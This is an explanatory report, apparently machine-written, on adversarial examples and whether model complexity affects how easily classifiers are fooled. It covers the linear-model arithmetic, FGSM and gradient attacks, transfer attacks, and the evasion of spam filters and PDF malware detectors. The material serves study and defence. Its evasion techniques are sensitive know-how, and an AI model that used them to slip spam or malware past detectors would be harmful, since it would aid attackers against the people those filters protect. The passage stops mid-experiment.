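# Does model complexity make machine-learning systems easier or harder to fool?

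## What does it mean to fool a model, and what makes a model complex?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into harmful and harmless. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, in which an algorithm sets the program's parameters (its internal numbers) by fitting them to labelled examples. Such a model can do very well on ordinary inputs and still give the wrong answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and fooling (or spoofing) a model means choosing an input that causes a wrong output. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists deep neural networks, support vector machines, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods among the models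 that researchers had already fooled with ease, and the US standards agency NIST still describes machine-learning systems as vulnerable. People disagree about whether complexity makes a model easier or harder to fool.

### Two small classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines an input x as positive (spam, say) when w · x > T, where w is the list of weights and T is the threshold. Suppose a filter gives the word "free" a weight of 2, "prize" 1.5, "meeting" −1 and "minutes" −1.5, with a threshold of 1.5. A message containing "free" and "prize" scores 3.5 and is blocked. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "minutes", the score drops to 1 and the message goes through. Each word contributes the same amount whatever else the message contains, so a spammer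 who finds a few words that lower the score can reuse them in every message.

A deep network stacks several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A small example is an email filter with two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the text mentions an attachment, x₂ is 1 if the email carries one, and each is otherwise 0. A mismatch is suspicious, so the filter should flag it. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁); the second adds them, and the filter flags any email whose total exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. No linear classifier, which flags an email when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > T, can do this. It would need w₁ > T and w₂ > T to flag the mismatches, but also 0 ≤ T and w₁ + w₂ ≤ T to pass the matches, and no numbers satisfy all four conditions.

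An attacker can fool the small network too. Someone sending an unannounced attachment can avoid the flag by mentioning it in the message. But the same edit to a message without an attachment would trigger the flag. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a change depends on the starting point, so the attacker has to work out which change will help for each input.

### What counts as a small change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a model classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that made the model give x + r that label while keeping x + r a valid image. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the model is a neural network, so they approximated it.

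Finding the shortest change requires a way to measure length, called a norm. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity size of the change is 0.01 and its l2 size is 0.01 × √784, or 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 has the same l2 size but an l-infinity size 28 times as large. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. A count, such as the number of words added, often makes more sense for emails and files.

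What counts as a small change also depends on the application. Attacks on images usually aim for a change that people don't notice, while a spammer starts with a message that is already malicious and only needs to preserve the sales pitch. The spammer also has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, because a serious attacker would make as much change as the constraints allow to get a confident wrong answer.

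Robustness is usually measured either by the size of the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over many inputs, or by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. These measures can rank two models differently. If fooling model A takes a change of 0.3 on every input, while fooling model B takes 0.1 on half its inputs and 0.9 on the other half, model B has the better average, 0.5 against 0.3. Yet at a budget of 0.2, model A keeps all its accuracy and model B loses half. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against a rising budget. Both measures also depend on the attack, since a weak attack misses small changes that would have worked and so makes the model look more robust than it is. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only the inputs that the model is guaranteed to classify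 correctly under every change within the budget.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, so the test is deliberately pessimistic. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it, and trying those inputs on the real target. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled with the target's outputs, and fooled the target only slightly less often than they did with full knowledge. Biggio told *Communications of the ACM* that this works because different classifiers tend to learn the same correlations from the data.

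### From spam filters to neural networks

The first models attacked were linear. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about the filter. The filter used naive Bayes, a method that in effect weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A modified filter that allowed for the spammer's best strategy missed only 93 under the same attack, but its designers had built it with exact knowledge of that attack.

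Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer had perfect knowledge of the filter, so they studied one who could only send test messages and see which were blocked. The spammer took one blocked message and one accepted message and changed one into the other, a word at a time, until the filter's verdict flipped. This produced a message at the boundary, where adding a single word would reveal whether that word helped. For features that are either present or absent, and changes that all count equally, they proved that a method of this kind finds a disguise requiring at most twice the minimum number of changes. In trials on filters trained with Hotmail messages, it usually came within 17% of the minimum, but it needed a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, and in a sizeable minority of runs it could not get started. Their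 companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, while one who could send test messages needed 30.

Nonlinear models seemed harder to fool, and Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, reported what looked like strong evidence. They compared two support vector machines (SVMs) as detectors of malicious PDF files, one linear and one using a radial basis function (RBF). The RBF model scores a file by its similarity to the training examples, with similarity fading quickly as distance grows. Their attack copied every feature of the most convincingly harmless file into 5,000 malicious ones. The linear model's accuracy fell to about 50%, while the RBF model missed 28 malicious files before the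 attack and 30 after it. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

It was not. Later in 2013 Biggio and colleagues, a team that now included Šrndić and Laskov, published an attack that worked directly on nonlinear models. It uses the gradient of the model's score, which is the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every point. For a neural network or an SVM with a smooth kernel, it varies from point to point, but the attacker can still calculate it with a formula. The attacker computes the gradient, uses it to change the file slightly so that it looks less malicious, and repeats, bringing the file back within the budget whenever a change exceeds it.

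On PDF files, the attack could only add keywords, and it evaded the linear SVM almost every time with 5 to 10 additions. The RBF model withstood somewhat more additions, and the neural network appeared much more robust. But the network's score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so for many files the gradient gave no useful direction and the search stalled. The attack did markedly better when the team added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, so some of the network's apparent robustness was due to a weakness in the search. Biggio and Roli concluded that the earlier test had provided little evidence about nonlinear models because its attack suited linear ones. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same kind of vulnerability in image networks while trying to interpret them.

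### What "complex" can mean

Part of the difficulty in comparing these results is that "complex" covers several properties, and they need not go together.

The most obvious measure of complexity is whether a model's function is linear or nonlinear, but this does not always match what most people would call complicated. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, is nonlinear yet easy to read. Šrndić and Laskov found it the easiest of their models to evade. Adding a single feature to a real malicious file was enough to change the verdict.

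Another measure of complexity is the number of parameters, a common proxy for capacity, which is the range of functions a model can represent. Lowd and Meek's linear spam filters used almost 290,000 features, each with its own weight. One of the neural networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled had 784 pixel inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs, for a total of about 89,400 weights. By this count, the linear model was more than three times as complex as the network.

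Regularisation is a penalty or constraint in training that keeps the learned function simple or smooth, so a loosely regularised model is more complex in that sense. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on handwritten digits, varying only the penalty on large weights. Test error rose from 7.4% under the lightest penalty to 20% under the heaviest, but the heavily penalised model also took larger changes to fool. Other training choices can matter just as much. Lowd and Meek's two spam filters had the same linear form and features, but one used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which fits the boundary between the classes directly. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam under ordinary conditions. But it relied more on a few words with very large weights, and an attacker with a full dictionary needed a median of 10 word changes to get a message past it, against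 23 for naive Bayes.

Finally, "complex" may describe the whole system around the model: its sensors, file formats, other software and points of access. It is hard to say in advance whether this kind of complexity makes a system easier or harder to fool. The PDF format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file, which made it easy to add keywords. But extra inputs can also be checked against each other. According to Communications of the ACM, one strategy in a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, is to compare several sensors, so that an attacker has to deceive them all consistently.

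An input's dimension, the number of values it contains, depends on the task rather than the model. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 values whether the model that receives it is linear or deep. But dimension can affect how easy the model is to fool. Lecture notes from MIT show that shifting every value in a linear model's input by ε, each in the direction that raises the score, moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by about 0.4 for the small image. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, it moves by about 75 if the weights stay the same size.

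The l2 size of a change also depends on the size of the image. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an l2 size of 0.28 on the small image and 3.9 on the photograph, which is why Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, favour the l-infinity norm when image sizes differ. Comparing a linear model on small digits with a deep network on large photographs therefore varies both the model and the image size. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this in their digit experiments by giving every model images of the same size, 784 pixels.

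### Three claims about complexity

This report covers three claims about complex models: that they are easier to fool, harder to fool, and harder to check.

Szegedy and colleagues leaned towards the view that complexity makes models easier to fool, suggesting that the expressiveness behind deep networks' success also leads them to learn solutions with counter-intuitive properties. Hava Siegelmann, who started the DARPA programme, goes further and regards the vulnerability as intrinsic to deep learning. Šrndić and Laskov's first results suggested the opposite, and they proposed that robustness and ease of interpretation are at odds. Their evidence did not hold up, but resisting attack might still require a more flexible model than a linear one.

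The claim about checking is independent of both. Anyone with a linear classifier's weights can work out the worst change within an l-infinity budget in one line of arithmetic. For a deep network, even the smallest change that fools it is hard to compute exactly, so a network might resist every small change without anyone being able to prove it. The four-word spam filter, by contrast, is trivial to check, but two words are enough to get a message past it.

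## Why can a linear classifier be fooled by changes too small to notice?

A linear classifier adds up contributions from all its input values, so changes too small to notice in any one value can greatly change the total if they all push it in the same direction. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that do this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this is enough to make a simple linear model vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions. Critics have disputed how much this explains, though not the arithmetic itself.

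### The worst possible change

We can write the score as w · x + b, where b is the threshold T with its sign reversed. The sign of the score then determines the class. If an attacker adds a change r to the input, the score becomes (w · x + b) + w · r, so it shifts by w · r whatever the original input was.

An l-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change each input value by at most ε. The MIT notes show that the attacker can then raise the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm ‖w‖₁. The change r = ε sign(w) reaches this maximum because it moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the score. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

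In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy gives an example with ten inputs and weights of 1 or −1. The model is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The original input scores −3, so the model gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving each value by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 in total, bringing the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each value by 0.0005 would raise the score by the same amount.

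Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for n inputs with an average weight size of m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε. They used the l-infinity norm because digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not react to changes below that precision, but a linear one adds them up.

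If an attacker can move the input only a limited straight-line distance (the l2 norm), the most effective direction is along w, which changes each value in proportion to its weight. A move of length t in that direction shifts the score by t‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 norm of w. The smallest l2 change that brings the input to the boundary is therefore |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Under the l-infinity norm, it is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁. Multiplying w and b by ten changes neither distance, because the score grows by the same factor as the norm, so large weights make a classifier fragile only if the scores are small by comparison.

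### Chosen changes and random noise

In the earlier example of a 28-by-28 image and weights of size 0.05, the 784 absolute weights add up to 39.2. With ε raised to 0.1, the worst change shifts the score by 3.92. If the image originally scored 2, the score drops to −1.92, and a logistic regression's probability for the correct class falls from 88% to 13%.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. Each pixel still contributes 0.005 in one direction or the other, but most contributions cancel, and the typical total is 0.005 × √784, or 0.14. The chosen change has √784, or 28, times the effect of the random one, even though the two are the same size under both norms and differ only in their pattern of signs. Random signs would have to produce a shift 14 times larger than usual to flip this decision.

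In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that every linear classifier has a gap of this order between the average l2 distance to the boundary and the average noise tolerance. Noise tolerance is the length that noise in a random direction can reach before its chance of flipping the decision exceeds some small probability p. For d input values and any p below 1/12, the noise tolerance is between √d / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √d / √(1 − 12p) times the distance to the boundary. For 784 inputs and p = 1%, it is between about 9 and 30 times that distance.

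Only the part of random noise that lies along w affects the score, and a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to w. Typically, about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along w, so the noise has to be about √d times as long as a chosen change to move the input as far towards the boundary.

Fawzi and his co-authors also measured the gap on linear SVMs, after scaling every image to length 1. On handwritten 4s and 5s, the smallest chosen change averaged 0.08, while the noise tolerance at p = 1% was 0.97, about 12 times as large. On small colour photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of more than 23. These ratios are smaller than √d, which is 28 for the digits and 55 for the photographs, because the tolerance at p = 1% depends on the 1% of random directions that point most towards the boundary. Those directions put more than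 about 2.3/√d of their length towards it, which predicts ratios of 12 and 24, close to the measured ones.

A linear classifier can therefore be stable under random noise and still be easy to fool. On average, an image of one digit was 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit, and the chosen change was only a ninth of that distance. For the photographs, the proportion was about a tenth.

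### A linear classifier on photographs

Karpathy tried the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. He shrank 1.2 million of them to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier directly on the colour values. Each category had its own 12,288 weights, about 12.3 million in all, and the classifier chose the category with the highest score. To make it answer "goldfish", he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. The weights gave him the direction of the change, so he didn't have to search for it. The attack worked on photographs and on random noise, and he could get almost any category he wanted with changes that people would not notice.

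However, the classifier was poor. The best version chose the right category 3.0% of the time and had it among its top five about 10% of the time, against 0.1% and 0.5% for guessing. Because it was already wrong about 97% of photographs, an attack could change few correct answers, and Karpathy accepted that the result had less impact than fooling a good network. But the attacker could still control which wrong answer the classifier gave, and this didn't require a model with depth or nonlinearity.

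Karpathy trained versions of the classifier with different amounts of regularisation. A lightly regularised version reached 2.8% accuracy, and he could make it 100% confident in a wrong category with images that looked virtually identical to the originals. A heavily regularised version had smoother weights and only 1.6% accuracy, but fooling it took visible changes. Both had 12,288 inputs, so the number of dimensions could not explain why one was easier to fool.

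### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the εmn argument considers only how adding inputs increases the shift an attacker can cause. Adding inputs also increases the original score if the new pixels and weights resemble the old ones, so the ratio of the shift to the score can stay the same.

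They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, found a similar result with digits of four sizes, from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36. Image size made almost no difference to the distance to the boundary once they divided that distance by the square root of the number of pixels.

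Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images for which small changes cannot fool a linear model. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. If the 5,000 weights on the right half have size 1 and the boundary is halfway between the classes, every image has a score of size 2,500. The l-infinity distance to the boundary is then 2,500 divided by 5,000, or 0.5. An attacker therefore has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, at which point a person could not name the class either. Small changes fail even though the input has 10,000 dimensions, far more than the digit images have.

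Even the standard example of a vulnerable linear model is less striking than it sounds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But they used ε = 0.25, which allows every pixel to change by a quarter of its range. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that changes of this size are easy to see, and argued that the pattern of changes is meaningful because the weights roughly resemble the average 3 minus the average 7.

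Their own explanation is the angle of the boundary. The boundary lies squarely between the two classes when w points along the line joining their average images. If w points elsewhere, the boundary is tilted and passes closer to the data. Tilting need not reduce accuracy. When real images hardly vary in some direction, a classifier can put a large weight on that direction with little effect on its decisions about them, but an attacker can freely alter an image in that direction. In one of their calculations, the variance of the images is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Turning the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the decisions.

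Tanay and Griffin produced such a tilt in the black-and-white task by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation effectively ignored the noise images, and its weights stayed within about 3 degrees of the ideal direction. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weights ended up 87 degrees away. Barely perceptible changes that looked like noise could then fool it. A linear model can therefore have imperceptible adversarial examples, but in this task they appeared only when the model overfitted.

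The objection shows that having many inputs does not guarantee a small distance to the boundary. The formulas still hold, as does the gap between chosen and random changes, for any linear classifier, including the one that separates black from white. The l-infinity distance, |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁, depends on how far the contributions to the score reinforce each other. In the black-and-white task they all point the same way, and the distance is 0.5. In the 784-pixel example, a score of 2 against a total weight of 39.2 means that most contributions cancel, so a change of 0.051 per pixel reaches the boundary. The attacker's contributions do not cancel, because the attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change. High dimension makes it possible for the input's contributions to cancel while the attacker's add up, but the data and the training determine whether this happens.

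High dimension may also matter because it makes badly placed boundaries far more common than good ones. Megyeri and colleagues considered how far a boundary through the origin, with weights of 1 or −1, lies from the point whose coordinates are all 1. With n inputs, the best such boundary is √n away, or 28 for 784 inputs. A boundary with random weights is only about 0.8 away on average, however large n is. Training usually starts from random weights, so it has to move the boundary to one of the rare positions far from the data. In their experiments, the distance to the boundary improved much more slowly than accuracy did, so stopping training when accuracy levels off may be too early for robustness.

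### Training against the worst change

Since the worst change has a formula, a designer can build it into the training of a linear model. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to be as hard as possible for the current model, which for most models requires a search at every step. Logistic regression needs no search. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and call y(w · x + b) the margin, which is positive when the model is right. Ordinary training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)). The worst change within an l-infinity budget of ε reduces every margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss always rises as the margin falls. The loss on the worst-case input is therefore

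log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

Minimising the average of this expression trains the model on the worst version of every example without constructing those versions. If the perturbation is instead limited to an l2 norm of δ, the margin shrinks by δ‖w‖₂.

Adversarial training resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues explain that adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss function, where its effect can shrink as margins grow. With the numbers used earlier, the penalty ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92. For an example with a margin of 2, the worst change raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06. For one with a margin of 10, the loss stays below 0.003. Weight decay imposes the same penalty however large the margins are. If a model can't achieve large margins in the first place, though, adversarial training makes its fit even worse.

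When adversarial training converges, it can reach the same solution as ordinary training with a particular l2 penalty on the weights. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, found this for linear regression with squared error on data from a single bell-shaped distribution. The training process determines the strength of the l2 penalty.

The usual intuition about weight decay is that smaller weights force an attacker to make bigger changes. But shrinking all the weights together shrinks the scores too and leaves the boundary where it was. Tanay's follow-up essay, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, offers a better explanation. When the weights are large, the loss depends almost entirely on the misclassified examples, so training tilts the boundary to accommodate a few awkward images. When a penalty keeps the weights small, every example affects the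 loss, and training pushes the boundary away from the data as a whole. For two classes of equal size, the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the averages. On 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin measured an angle of about 4 degrees under their strongest regularisation and 83 degrees under their weakest. By this formula, the weak setting leaves only about an eighth of the possible distance.

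But regularisation can't increase the distance between the class averages, and Fawzi and his co-authors proved that this distance limits how hard to fool any linear classifier can be. If the classes are equally common and b is zero, the average distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages, plus an allowance for errors. Half the distance was 0.14 for their 4s and 5s and 0.06 for the photographs. When the averages are that close, no training method can make a linear classifier both accurate and hard to fool.

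Within that limit, regularisation still helps, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. Megyeri and colleagues found that on 3s and 7s, strengthening the penalty kept increasing the distance to the boundary but tended to reduce accuracy. A designer who tunes the penalty for accuracy alone will therefore choose one that is too weak for robustness. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the logistic regression that had failed on 99% of attacked digits. They started from the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with a strong l2 penalty. The error rate under the same attack fell to 59%, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Some of the remaining errors are understandable, because the altered digits look ambiguous even to people.

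The penalty also has to apply to the values that the attacker changes. Tanay and Griffin showed this by rescaling the digit images before training, which is common practice. In one test, they rescaled each pixel according to how much it varied across the images. This magnified tiny differences in pixels near the edge, which hardly vary, so an attacker could change the classification without touching the digit. In another, they used whitening, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary digits, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. At that scale, even random noise could change its answer.

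## Why are deep networks fooled as well?

The formulas for linear classifiers don't apply directly to deep networks because they require each input value to have a fixed weight. In a deep network, the effect of changing one value depends on all the others. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks that ignore small changes, although this flexibility could in principle allow it. Researchers first attributed this weakness to too much nonlinearity and then to too little, and they still don't agree. Their explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a model becomes more complex.

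### Rare pockets of wrong answers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space. A test set would almost never include a point from these pockets, yet there would be a pocket near almost every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, or fractions. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly not a fraction, but there are fractions as close as you like to every point on the line.

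Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every fraction. It is right about practically every number picked at random, but an arbitrarily small change to the number can fool it. They objected that nobody had explained why training would give a network such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered the idea only as a possible explanation, and pointed to the networks' strong nonlinearity.

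In their measurements, one digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified every training image after changes chosen to fool it. These changes had a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, yet the network made no errors on the same images after random noise of size 0.1. This gap is not evidence of pockets, though it seemed to fit that explanation, because linear classifiers show the same gap and their boundaries are flat.

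They also calculated a Lipschitz constant for each layer of AlexNet, a deep network for photographs. This is an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change. The limits for its eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. Such a high limit allows very abrupt changes in the output but doesn't show that they occur, because the layers may never all reach their maximum on the same change.

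Other results are evidence against the pockets explanation, at least if pockets are accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. They took changes that fooled the first network, enlarged them to a size of 0.1 per pixel, and tested them on the second. Its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks trained from different random starting points, which should cancel the quirks of any one network. The group's error rate was still 91.1% under an attack designed for the whole group, and 87.9% under an attack designed for just one member.

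### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are fooled because they are too linear. A ReLU network is exactly linear between the points where its units switch on or off. Designers favour functions like ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Even when they use the S-shaped sigmoid function, they tune the network to stay mostly on the nearly straight middle of the curve. If a network behaves like a linear classifier around each image, an attack designed for linear classifiers should work on it.

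To construct this attack, let J(x) be the network's loss on an input x with its correct label. The loss rises as the network's answer gets worse. Let g be the gradient of J at x, with one number for each input value. For a small change r,

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g · r.

The attacker can't alter J(x), so the aim is to make g · r as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. This is the same problem as for a linear classifier, with g in place of the weights, and the solution has the same form:

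r = ε sign(g).

The loss should then rise by about ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient calculation, which the network's training software can already do. The method finds the exact worst change for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the linear approximation.

The two-input email filter described earlier shows how the approximation can fail. Its total is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂, and it flags any total above 0.5. Suppose the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and an email has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.1 each brings the total to 0.4, and the email passes. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.6 each gives x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, so the total is again 0.6 and the email is flagged. The larger change crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where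 one ReLU switches off, the other switches on and the gradient reverses.

In practice, a single step was often enough. FGSM changed the answer of a network that classifies photographs from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two models on handwritten digits altered with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong. But the maxout network was more confident in its wrong answers, at 97.6% on average compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

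### How strong is the evidence for linearity?

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along a straight line in the FGSM direction, varying the step size ε, and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. If adversarial examples were in tiny pockets, the line should have passed in and out of them. The direction of the change mattered more than the exact point it reached. This also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since the attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss in both.

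"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. A softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network classified images of digits that had been altered with FGSM to fool a maxout network. An RBF network is confident in a class only near a learned centre, so it is much less linear. On the images that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Those figures partly reflect how often each model made any error at all. Counting only images that both maxout and the other model got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with maxout 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

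The difference supports the idea that a deep network resembles the linear classifier trained on the same data. But guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce about 11% agreement, so even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so any reasonable model would confuse the same pairs. The test also used images made by FGSM, a method that exploits linear behavior.

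The RBF network's confidence is stronger evidence. The network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but its confidence fell sharply on those it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed the models random noise, counting any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images and the softmax classifier on 59.8%, while the RBF network made none. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, whereas an RBF score falls.

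However, an RBF network is less useful as a classifier because it recognises little beyond inputs close to its centres. The team tried to build deep networks with similar units, but every version that resisted attack fitted even its training data poorly. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

### Where the linear view falls short

Attacks that take many small steps work better than FGSM's single step, which would find the worst change if the network were linear throughout the attacker's budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), like the gradient attack on PDF files, recalculates the gradient after each step and stays within the budget. Small steps help because the attacker can notice when the gradient reverses, as in the email filter. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) takes the advantage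 of such attacks as a sign that local nonlinearity matters.

The linear view also doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. The changes that fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, were barely visible and looked like random noise. Tanay and Griffin had seen linear models fail this way only when overfitting tilted the boundary, so they suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of this tilt. Penalising large weights might not prevent the tilt, because a small weight deep inside a network does not guarantee a small response to changes in the pixels.

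This remains a hypothesis based on resemblance. It also does not fully explain the results from the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of the data. If the tilt came from fitting the oddities of one training set, an attack should not carry over to a network trained on a different set. At their original size, the changes that fooled the first network caused only 5.9% errors on the second, compared with 2.4% for noise. When enlarged, they caused the 43% reported above. So the weakness seems to be partly specific to each network and partly due to something the two halves of the data have in common.

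Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, offered a reason for tilting that doesn't depend on unusual training images. Suppose an image has N values, but real images vary in only M directions, where M is much smaller than N. The training data then determine the boundary's angle in those M directions but not in the other N − M, where it is essentially random. With so many undetermined directions, the boundary is very likely to pass close to the data in at least one of them.

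They then argued that a complex classifier can do well in high dimensions only if the data occupy few directions, and that the same conditions make it vulnerable. Their argument is informal and depends on how training treats the unused directions. In a linear model, gradient descent leaves the weights in those directions at their starting values. If those weights start at zero, or a penalty shrinks them towards zero, the boundary doesn't tilt in those directions.

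### Patterns that are useful but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many of the directions an attacker uses contain real information about the class. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

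Suppose one pixel is 0.02 brighter than average in every picture of a dog and 0.02 darker in every picture of a cat. Dividing the pixel's difference from average by 0.02 gives a feature with a usefulness of 1, which sorts the pictures perfectly. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.03 can lower the usefulness by 1.5, to −0.5, so the feature now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using this pixel.

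To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network would put it in a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

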